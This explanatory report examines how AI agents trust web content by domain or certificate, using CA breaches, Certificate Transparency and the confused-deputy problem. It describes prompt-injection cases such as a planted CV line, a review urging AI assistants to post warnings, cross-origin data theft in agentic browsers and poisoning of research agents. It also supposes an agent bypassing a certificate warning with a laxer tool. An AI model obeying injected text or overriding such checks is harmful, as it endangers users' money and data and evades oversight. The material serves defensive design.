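# Trusting Web Content by Its Domain or Its Signer: What Certificate, Redirect and Allowlist Failures Show About AI Agents

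## What a domain name or a signature tells an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a search engine, an email account or a command line. It reads text from strangers and often has access to things they would want, such as a user's messages or a logged-in shopping account. Its developers must therefore decide which text it may read, what it should believe, whose instructions it should follow and where it may send data. They often use an allowlist, which is a list of approved domains, addresses or publishers. The agent can interact freely with anything on the list, and the surrounding software blocks everything else or asks the user first.

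The idea of trusting content by its domain or signer comes from the system the web uses to identify sites, which is decades old and mostly works well. That system only lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site in the address bar, and an agent needs to know much more before it acts on what it finds there.

### From the user's task to the agent's action

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a decent kettle at a well-known online shop and order it. The agent's software adds the request to the model's context (the text the model works from), next to the developer's instructions. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured output requesting the shop's kettle page. Ordinary software then looks up the shop's server, checks its certificate and opens an encrypted channel. The server sends the page, and the software converts it to text and adds it to the context. The model now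 works from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page together. Its next output may be an answer for the user or another tool call. If that call presses the "buy" button, the shop charges the user's card.

The certificate check finishes before the model processes any of the page. After that, nothing separates a shop's product description from the customer reviews below it unless the developer has added markers, and those markers are also just text.

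Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, covers any text in a page, message or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. SQL injection looks similar, in that an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Engineers solved that problem by passing data to the database separately from commands, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully cure prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

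Filters offer limited protection against prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, like the plausible story a fraudster tells a call-centre worker. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT arrived as an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests that used a prompt about the user's new-employee process. Detecting such a message amounts to detecting a lie, and a filter often lacks the context that would expose it.

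### Domains, origins and certificates

A domain is a registered name such as example.com. One organisation registers it, but any number of people may write the pages under it. Browsers mostly work with a smaller unit, the origin, which consists of the scheme (such as https), the host name and the port. A shop's main site and its help site may share a domain but be different origins because their host names differ. The same-origin policy prevents a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another unless the other allows it, so a malicious site in one tab cannot read a bank statement open in the next.

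The finer unit makes no difference for the kettle page, since the description and the reviews come from the same origin. An agent can also reach across origins where a web page cannot. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents early that year. They found that in several of them, the same-origin policy was now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. On their own test pages, they carried out a complete cross-origin data theft against ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. They also found the preconditions for the same attack, should an injection succeed, in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

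Certificates tie an encrypted connection to a domain. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches, by its signature, that a key belongs to a domain or a publisher. Every browser or operating system has a root store, the list of root CAs it accepts. A root CA normally keeps its own key offline and signs an intermediate certificate, which lets another key sign the certificates of individual sites on its behalf. The browser checks the signatures upward from the site's certificate until it reaches a root in its store.

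The chain can be longer than three links. One default chain from Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates to websites automatically, runs from the site's certificate to an intermediate called YE1, then to Root YE, ISRG Root X2 and ISRG Root X1. In August 2026 the root stores did not yet contain Root YE, but browsers accepted it through cross-signing, in which one CA signs another's certificate so that software trusting the first also accepts the second. A CA can also revoke a certificate, withdrawing it before it expires and publishing the withdrawal for software to check. Signed programs work in much the same way, with a publisher's name in place of the domain.

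In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) explained on behalf of Let's Encrypt that a basic, domain-validated certificate only ties a key to a domain. It carries no information about the site's reputation, safety or operator. He also argued that certificate authorities (CAs) could not vouch for a site's safety even if they tried, because they see little of its content after issuing the certificate, and that content can change much faster than they can issue and revoke certificates. A single bad page may also sit on an otherwise harmless site. And an attacker whom one CA turns away can go to another, so screening is only as strict as the laxest CA. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for some years, but it stopped in January 2019.

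For an extended validation (EV) certificate, which is a stricter type, the CA verifies the legal entity that controls the site, including its registration number and place of business. Yet *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the current rules from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on standards, disclaim any assurance that the named company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with. People have long read more into certificates than this. iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that a 2021 Google study found only 11 percent of participants correctly understood the browser's lock icon, which most phishing sites also display.

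### Five questions that an allowlist merges

When a developer puts a domain on an allowlist, that one entry tends to stand in for the answers to five separate questions:

1. Connection: has the agent really reached the site named in the address?
2. Authorship: did the site's owner write this text?
3. Accuracy: is the text right?
4. Authority: may the text give the agent instructions?
5. Audience: who can read what the agent sends there?

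This report applies these five questions to every case that follows, from stolen signing keys to leaking assistants. A valid certificate settles only the question of connection. Encryption partly addresses the question of audience, because it keeps eavesdroppers from reading the data in transit, but it doesn't limit who reads the data once it arrives.

Suppose a shop's page for a kettle includes a review by a customer nobody at the shop has met. The customer writes that the handle cracked after two weeks, then urges any AI assistant reading the page to post its own warning for the sake of other buyers.

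The connection is to the real shop, but the review's author is a stranger writing in space the shop supplied. The review's accuracy is unknown. The handle may well have cracked, and an angry customer's review could easily be more truthful than the description above it, which the shop wrote to sell kettles. However accurate the review is, the reviewer has no authority to add a task to the user's request for a kettle. The audience also depends on what the agent sends. A delivery address typed at the checkout goes to the shop and any firms that handle its orders, while a posted warning is open to everyone, including the reviewer, even though both go to the same domain over the same kind of connection.

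*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, includes a similar example in which a product review poses as a safety alert. The attack counts as a success when the agent posts a damaging review of its own. The victim is the seller, who may have done nothing more than allow reviews.

Instructions injected into web pages often come from the site's owner. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best count so far, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and, with two further sources, confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. In the main crawl, site operators had written 80.6 percent of them, third-party contributors such as people posting job advertisements 17.6 percent, and commenters 1.8 percent. Many of the operators were defending themselves, either by ordering AI crawlers not to copy personal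 details or by setting traps to expose bots. Whatever the motive, the agent had no reason to obey these instructions, even though the site's owner wrote them.

In the same study's 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to around 1 percent or less when the page kept its structure. But Khodayari and colleagues found their examples by searching for known phrases, most of them blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Such a search would mostly miss the subtler, more plausible messages that OpenAI describes, so we can probably infer little from the low figures about how often models would obey those.

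Some harmful text contains no instructions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web and write reports with citations. Pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23 percent of what three open systems retrieved, and the same few pages kept coming back for different questions on a topic. The researchers altered the search results before they reached the agent, without changing the live web. When a search returned the altered text, as few as 13 added words on a single page got an invented product or business into 38 to 51 percent of the reports. The added words only recommended something, so even a perfect detector of instructions would have let them through. The problem was who wrote them and whether they were true, and they appeared on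 domains that almost any allowlist would include.

### Lists for reading, sending and obeying

An allowlist may control which pages enter the agent's context, where the agent can send data, or whose text counts as an instruction. Developers don't have to use the same list for all three, and there are good reasons not to.

OpenAI uses security engineers' distinction between a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the system, such as a web page it will read. A sink is a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a message or following a link. An attacker needs both. A shop's website may be safe to read prices from but dangerous as a sink if its pages can publish what the agent types. Reading a page can also send private data, because every page request goes to somebody's server and the requested address can contain that data. Moving data to someone who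 should not have it is called data exfiltration.

The lists should therefore differ in length. A reading list can be fairly long if the agent treats what it reads as claims to weigh, and shortening it can make the agent's work worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed all user-written pages, the attack stopped but the quality of the reports fell. A sending list should be short, and its entries should probably be narrower than whole domains. The list of parties to obey needs hardly any domains, because for most tasks it consists of the user and the developer.

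### Why trust does not pass along a chain

Any allowlist depends on delegated trust, which means relying on another party's judgement about whom or what to trust. The user trusts the developer's list, the developer trusts the shop, and the shop lets its customers write on its site. Letting customers write is not the same as vouching for them, so this is not transitive trust, where A trusts C because A trusts B and B vouches for C.

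Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, a paper first given at a 1996 workshop on security protocols, argued that no such inference holds by itself. Their worry was practical. If trust passed along automatically, B could add to the things A takes on trust without A's consent, and sometimes without A knowing. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, later set the argument out in steps. Alice trusts Bob about some statement X when, if she believes that Bob says X, she believes X. This has two parts. She thinks him honest, so that if he says X she concludes he believes it, and she thinks him competent, so that if he believes X she believes it too. Now suppose that Alice accepts all of the following:

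1. Alice trusts Bob about X, both as honest and as competent.
2. Bob trusts Carol about X.
3. Carol says X to Alice.

Carol has told Alice X. One argument that Alice should believe it is that if Bob knew what Alice knows, he would believe that Carol says X. He trusts Carol, so he would believe X, and Alice thinks he is competent, so she should believe X too. Oddly, this argument never uses Bob's honesty, so it would reach the same conclusion even if he were a liar. Its first step is wrong because Carol might not say the same thing to Bob, or it might mean something different to him.

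Christianson gives a case in which every premise is true but the conclusion is false. Carol holds the backup of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power while he is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that he still has it, or destroy it, so that nobody else gets it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows that this sort of message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice thinks the string is the key. Alice was right to trust Bob, who has told her nothing, and Bob was right to trust Carol. For the inference to hold, Alice would have to knowingly adopt a further premise, such as that Carol would tell Bob the same thing she tells Alice and mean it in the same sense.

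He also gives an everyday example. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always given him excellent service. Carol did so because she would like to go out with him, so Alice is treated like any other customer, though nobody has lied to her.

Not everyone uses the word this way. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University teaching slide, gives the opposite rule, that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the slide describes systems that people have built, and Christianson agrees that something passes along in them, which he calls reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. That need not expose her to much risk if she can check the result herself, but otherwise she bears a risk she didn't choose.

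Certificate chains pass acceptance along because their designers programmed the software to accept any intermediate that an accepted root signs. In a hierarchy where each authority has to vouch for the next, a client who wants one stranger's key ends up trusting every authority in the tree, which Christianson called "hopelessly risky". Even so, the chain only passes along the belief that a certain key belongs to a certain name. An agent reading the kettle page has less to go on, because the shop has given its customers an account and a text box but has not vouched for anything they write.

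### The confused deputy

An agent can also do harm without believing anything false, because it has powers that the writer of a text lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

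The compiler had the right to access that file but the customer did not, and the compiler had no way to specify whose permission it was using. Hardy considered the obvious repairs inadequate. Refusing that one file name would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and refusing the whole directory might block users who had good reason to write there. He preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify one file and authorise the holder to write to it. A customer could then pass on only the access he already had.

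A domain allowlist is much like the compiler's permission that caused the trouble. It covers a whole site, as that permission covered a whole directory, and it applies whether the idea of writing to the site came from the user or from a stranger's review.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A model has no dependable way to keep its user's wishes apart from a stranger's text, whereas programmers can repair a compiler so that it keeps its two authorities apart. He recommends limits outside the model and endorses a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is severe in the kettle example, because once the review is in the context, the agent could do only what the shop would let the reviewer do, which does not include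 spending the user's money. A developer who wants the order to go through must keep the review away from the part of the agent that pays. A list of approved domains does not help, because the review and the checkout are on the same domain.

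## The DigiNotar breach of 2011 and the public logs that followed

A valid certificate should at least show which site a browser has connected to. In August 2011, however, someone used a false certificate for Google's domain to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The certificate carried the signature of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that served notaries, lawyers and government departments, and whose root most browsers accepted. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report for the Dutch interior ministry, reconstructs the case.

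### The break-in

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a room that staff could enter only with a door card, a hand scan and a PIN, but the servers were much easier to reach over the network. The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, moved through the office network and reached the CA servers on 1 July. The intruder compromised all eight. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, lists the weaknesses: outdated software on the web servers, no antivirus protection on the machines that Fox-IT examined, and a single Windows domain for all the CA servers, so that one weak password gave access to all of them.

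To sign a certificate, the intruder needed an active signing key as well as control of a server. The keys were in a separate hardware device, and an employee had to activate each one with a smartcard and a PIN. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when anyone had done this. But some servers had been automatically signing routine lists of revoked certificates, so their keys must already have been active. The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July.

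Fox-IT eventually identified 531 false certificates. Prins counted 344 that named domains and 187 that were labelled "Root CA", though he believed the latter could not sign other certificates. Twenty-six were for Google's whole domain, including Gmail. Others named Facebook, Twitter, Skype, the Tor anonymity network, the CIA and several rival CAs. The true total may be higher, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The certificate used against Google's users was missing from the CA system's records.

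### Six weeks without a warning

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when a broken routine check started working again and showed that the certificates issued did not match the firm's administrative records. It revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July, for a total of 332 of the 531 false certificates. The ones it missed included the Google certificate that the attacker would use. According to VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement from DigiNotar's parent company, an outside audit had concluded at the time that DigiNotar had revoked all of them. On 28 July DigiNotar found that someone in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates was still valid, but it still did not alert the browser makers. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, also faults DigiNotar for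 not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

Heavy use of the Google certificate began on 4 August. The attacker also had to divert traffic, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did this by planting false answers in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses. People who typed Google's address then reached the attacker's server, which presented a certificate their browsers accepted. The attacker could probably read their email and copy their passwords and login cookies. With access to a mailbox, the attacker could also reset the owner's passwords on other services.

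Revocation should have offered a second chance to stop this. Many browsers queried the CA's server to check whether a certificate had been revoked. When DigiNotar's server had no record of a certificate, it returned "good", as the technical standard then prescribed, because it was meant to report revocations. It returned "good" for the Google certificate 654,313 times. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate missing from a list of known ones.

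The victim count also comes from those requests. Hoogstraaten and colleagues traced them to 298,140 addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Prins had first put the share above 99 percent. Most of the addresses sampled from the rest were proxies or other relays, which people in Iran could have been using. The number of people affected is uncertain, because several users can share an address, one user can have several addresses, and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent the request.

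### Exposure, removal and bankruptcy

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome used an extra check called certificate pinning, which accepted only a short built-in list of CAs for Google's own sites. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), published the next day, described DigiNotar as a CA that "should not issue certificates for Google". Pinning was easy for Google because it made both the browser and the sites. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected in a comment under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that building such lists into a browser does not scale. He allowed that it might be better than nothing for a while.

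DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. VASCO said the next day that it expected the damage to this part of the business to be "minimal". Mozilla had already decided to remove DigiNotar completely, and said it did so because DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and people were using them in real attacks. It at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under a separate Dutch government root, because the government believed they were safe. After an audit, the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September. Google rejected all of DigiNotar's CAs the same day. US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), a notice from the American government's computer emergency team, records that Microsoft removed DigiNotar's roots from its trust list for Windows.

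Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (6 September 2011) explains that Firefox could still have accepted DigiNotar's certificates after the root was deleted if another CA had cross-signed them. Mozilla therefore put the root and several intermediates on a list of certificates that Firefox must always refuse. The same problem can arise with any allowlist whose members can vouch for others, since a removed entry may be accepted again if a remaining one vouches for it.

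A court in Haarlem declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. But most of its remaining public certificates stayed valid until 1 November, and the Dutch tax administration kept using some after that date, with additional security measures.

### Any CA could vouch for any name

Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, and choosing its own CA more carefully would not have protected it, because any CA with a root in a browser's store could sign certificates for every domain on the web. DigiNotar sold less than €100,000 worth of website certificates in the first half of 2011, yet a browser without pinning trusted a DigiNotar certificate for Google's domain as much as one from any other CA.

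The system was therefore only as secure as its weakest CA, and adding CAs made it less secure. Suppose a browser accepts 200 CAs and each has, independently, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. These figures are illustrative, and they understate the risk because a competent attacker looks for the weakest CA instead of picking one at random. According to *Safeguarding Internet Trust* (2024), an essay on the governance of root stores, browser makers or operating-system vendors have had to withdraw trust from a CA in a major case every 1.23 years on average. Many accepted roots belong to CAs that issue only dozens or hundreds of certificates a year.

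Comodo, another CA, had suffered a similar attack that March but handled it far better. An intruder took over an account at one of its partner firms and ordered nine certificates for seven names, including login pages at Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) states that it revoked all nine on discovery and alerted the browser makers immediately. Comodo could confirm only that the intruder had received one of them. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Mozilla heard about the attack the following evening, and Firefox blocked the certificates by 22 March. Mozilla regretted not telling the public sooner and worried that Comodo relied so heavily on partners whose network security it did not oversee, but it left Comodo in its root store. The same attacker may have carried out both attacks, since Fox-IT found a phrase on a DigiNotar server that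 had also appeared in the Comodo case. Comodo inferred from circumstantial evidence that a state was probably responsible, whereas Fox-IT's public findings only place the intruder in Iran.

### How Certificate Transparency works

In both cases the public, and the owners of the names, depended on the CA to admit what had happened. Mozilla wrote after the DigiNotar breach that "the integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy". Certificate Transparency (CT) makes a CA's output public as a matter of routine. Laurie and colleagues (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, specified the version that browsers still use, in which CAs submit their certificates to public logs that anyone can read. The process now usually runs as follows:

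1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends the logs a pre-certificate, which has the same contents but which browsers will not accept from a website.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, typically up to 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, which the website then presents to every visitor.
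4. The browser checks the signatures on the timestamps and refuses the certificate if there are too few from logs it accepts.
5. The log adds the certificate to its public record.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates in their names.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) compares the rules of the main browsers. Chrome, Firefox and Safari each require two timestamps, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.

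The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that makes later changes detectable. It depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. In practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Suppose a log contains four certificates with the hashes a, b, c and d. The log combines them in pairs and then combines the results:

T = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

Here H is the hash function, and T is the tree head, which the log's operator signs and publishes. A change to any of the four certificates would change T. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator only has to supply d and H(a, b). Anyone with the certificate can compute c, combine it with those two values and check whether the result is T. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so about 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion certificates.

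A similar calculation shows that the operator has only added certificates to the log. If four more certificates arrive and their combined hash is E, the new tree head is H(T, E). Someone who kept T can ask for E and check that H(T, E) matches the new head. If the operator had removed or altered one of the first four certificates, the check would fail.

### Detection and its limits

If CT had been in force, any browser that required timestamps would have rejected a Google certificate without them. To get timestamps, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to send the certificate to logs outside DigiNotar's network, where the intruder could not delete the entry and Google could have found it within about a day. Instead, seven weeks passed between the intruder's first success and the forum post. CT has since helped to expose misconduct, including false certificates from Symantec, then a major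 CA.

CT does not prevent a CA from signing a false certificate, and browsers will accept one that has the required log timestamps. An attacker can use it until a monitor notices it and somebody acts. Usually only the domain's owner can tell that a certificate is false, so owners who ignore the logs get little benefit from them. The standard by Laurie and colleagues does not specify how to respond, and relies on the existing ways of dealing with wrongly issued certificates.

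A browser checks that a log has signed a timestamp promising to include a certificate, but none of the browsers that Treitz and Künnemann documented checks for itself that the certificate was included. Asking the log would take time and reveal which sites the user visits. Without this check, a dishonest log operator could sign a timestamp for a false certificate and never publish the certificate, or show different versions of the log's tree to different people.

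Treitz and Künnemann analysed these possibilities with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols against an attacker who controls the network. They found that if the log was honest, CT would always identify those responsible for a false certificate without blaming anyone innocent. They also found that an addition called SCT auditing could remove the need to assume an honest log. In Chrome's version, users who opt in send timestamps from a random sample of certificates to Google, which checks that the logs contain those certificates. This could expose a dishonest log, though the sample may miss any single omission.

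CT also has no effect on what a site publishes. It protects people from unlogged certificates only if their software rejects them, and much software outside the browser does not.

### What this means for a list of domain names

The failure in Iran concerned the connection, one of the five questions, but it spread to the other four. The attacker could control everything the user read and receive everything the user sent. An allowlist of domain names would not have helped, because the name in the address was correct. An entry for Google's domain admits anyone who can present an acceptable certificate for it. Whether a certificate is acceptable depends on the software that fetches the page, including its root store and whether it requires CT timestamps, so two agents with identical allowlists can have quite different protection.

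The attack came to light because one user saw a warning and asked about it in public. An agent might treat the same warning as a failed download, try again with a tool that makes fewer checks, and finish the task without anyone learning of the attack. Developers can prevent this by making it impossible for the model to override certificate errors and by reporting those errors to a person.

False certificates are still a rare danger for most agents. The attacker in Iran needed both a breached CA and a way to divert traffic, and an attacker today would also have to get past the logs.

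## How browser makers admit and remove certificate authorities

The list of CAs that a browser accepts, called a root store, is an allowlist. A root program decides which CAs go into the store, and it usually belongs to the maker of a browser or an operating system. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021), a study of how these lists differ, notes that each maker sets its own standards for admission and removal. Mozilla has had a published policy for its list since 2004. Firefox has its own store, while Safari and Edge use those of Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems. Chrome also relied on the operating system's store until Google built one for it and launched a root program in 2022.

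### Entry, audits and incident reports

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) allows a root certificate to stay in Chrome only while its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google judges that value mainly by actual use, such as how much websites and Chrome itself rely on the root's certificates.

A CA applies through the Common CA Database, a shared record of roots, intermediates and audits. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* describes an initial check that the CA's entry is complete, then a public discussion. The CA needs at least one complete audit before it applies. It must also have generated its root key within the past five years and have an auditor's written confirmation of how it did so. According to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a new root typically takes two to three years to enter the major stores.

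Once admitted to a root store, a CA must follow the Baseline Requirements, the CA/Browser Forum's minimum rules for issuing website certificates. These include how a CA checks that an applicant controls a domain and when it must revoke a certificate. Google adds its own stricter rules, but no single organisation can excuse a CA from the Baseline Requirements. An outside auditor examines each CA at least once a year, and the audits must continue without a gap until the CA destroys its key or the root is removed from the store.

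A CA must also publish a report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, each time it breaks the rules, however harmless the breach seems. The report includes a timeline, the number of affected certificates, the cause and a dated list of repairs. Other CAs, browser makers and the public can question the report there.

When Google withdraws trust from a CA, it normally sets a cut-off date. If a certificate's earliest Certificate Transparency timestamp falls on or before that date, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires. If the timestamp is later, Chrome shows the user a full-page warning. The CA can't avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate, because the timestamp comes from a log that someone else runs. Google removes the CA's root once the last of the older certificates has expired.

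A cut-off date suits a CA that has been careless, but it would have done little against DigiNotar, because the false certificates already existed and browsers had to reject them at once.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec, better known for antivirus software, had bought several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte. In January 2015, more than 30 percent of the valid certificates on the web were Symantec's.

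That autumn Google reported a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that the company found several more in the CT logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

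A worse problem emerged in January 2017, after someone posted about odd certificates on Mozilla's security mailing list. Symantec had allowed four partner firms to check applicants and issue certificates under its intermediates, and the certificates did not show which firm was responsible. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of failures that Symantec confirmed was accurate, attributes 127 bad certificates to one partner, CrossCert in South Korea. Some named domains that CrossCert had never checked, and others contained typing errors or filler such as "test". CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

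Symantec checked its partners mainly by reading their audits, and it read them badly. CrossCert had narrowed its audit's scope to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016, and its audit showed untrained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Mozilla admits that it was lax too. It raised no objection when it received Symantec's own 2015 audits, which listed several violations.

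Google announced in March 2017 that the problem covered at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127, SC Magazine reported. The two companies were probably counting different things. Investigators had confirmed 127 bad certificates, but the four partners had issued more than 30,000, and some of their records were too poor to show whether they had made the proper checks. Google treated a certificate as a failure if nobody could show that it had been properly checked.

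Removing Symantec at once would have broken a large part of the web. Its certificates accounted for 42 percent of Firefox's certificate checks, although Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption because it was weighted heavily toward busy sites. Google first proposed that Chrome reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates in steps, down to nine months. Site owners complained that they could not tell when their sites would stop working. Böck (2017) noted in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert* that the final plan was significantly milder.

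Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives the timetable. DigiCert, a rival CA that was buying Symantec's certificate business, would issue all new certificates from December 2017. Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, the last stage reached users gradually over several weeks. Mozilla had also planned to act in October but waited for the next version of Firefox. Its *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains that well over 1 percent of the million most popular sites still had the old certificates, even though DigiCert was replacing them free.

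The removal therefore took 21 months from the mailing-list post and about three years from the discovery of the test certificates. Symantec gave up the business, but site owners had to do much of the work, replacing certificates they had bought in good faith. One participant in Google's public discussion, who had already lost a site's certificates when Google rejected another CA, StartCom, complained that Google was hurting "innocent bystanders". Another replied that they should blame the CA they had chosen. Google pointed out that a careless CA also endangers a larger group, the site owners who have never been its customers.

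### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock

Google has since acted faster, and its stated reasons have had more to do with how CAs respond to their mistakes. Entrust, another of the oldest CAs, had difficulties with Mozilla and other root programs dating back to 2020, according to Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024). Within hours of that article's publication, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Google cited six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and too little progress after public incident reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Update Will Block Entrust Certificates by November 2024* (2024). Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set the cut-off at 12 November, four and a half months after the announcement.

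Google gave Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary only two months' notice, announcing on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would not trust certificates they issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) repeats much of the case against Entrust and adds that the two CAs' conduct over the past year showed "a loss of integrity". Some of the affected certificates named Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, as their issuer, so government websites probably had to change CA too.

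Site owners again had to move to another authority, though the cut-off date gave them time. A customer could get one last certificate in July and wait until it expired to move. Companies that used these certificates on internal networks could override Google's decision by adding the root to their own machines.

*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the practitioner blog Unmitigated Risk, describes how CAs typically reach this point. They report a shallow cause, such as a bug or a missed review, then repeat the mistake, and they promise repairs they don't deliver. Some argue that the rule they broke has no bearing on security. Such replies damage a CA's standing because incident reports are among the few ways a root program can see how the CA operates. A root program can therefore remove a CA without evidence that an attacker used one of its certificates.

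### The Fina certificates and lists that disagree

Browser makers don't have to follow one another's decisions. On 3 September 2025, a post on Mozilla's mailing list revealed that Fina, a small Croatian CA, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that translates domain names into network addresses. Ars Technica (2025), in *The number of mis-issued 1.1.1.1 certificates grows*, put the total at 12 and reported that Cloudflare called the episode an "unacceptable lapse in security". Someone who held the key to one of these certificates and could divert a user's traffic might have read the user's domain look-ups, or changed the answers to send the user to a false site.

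Microsoft's root store accepted Fina, but those of Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, according to Unmitigated Risk (2025). Users of Edge and other programs that rely on that store were exposed, but Chrome users on the same computer were not. An agent that fetched pages through software that relies on Microsoft's store would also have been exposed.

Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates, so Windows users were exposed to the risk of a CA that hardly any of them needed. According to the same post, an accident was more likely than an attack, since Fina had made the mistake repeatedly and openly. The certificates were in the public CT logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for those logs, but apparently nobody acted on the entries, and two of the certificates were still valid about four months after Fina issued them.

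### SECOM's cross-certificate

A root program can also accept a CA without knowing it. In August 2026, the Japanese CA SECOM filed an incident report, *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate*, that describes how this happened to Chrome.

In April 2024 SECOM created two intermediates under its new root for a separate organisation, Japan Registry Services (JPRS), to operate. Chrome did not accept the new root, so SECOM did not have to tell Google about the intermediates. On 9 April 2025 SECOM cross-signed the new root with an older one that Chrome accepted. Chrome could then follow a chain from the old root through the new one to both JPRS intermediates, and began to accept their certificates.

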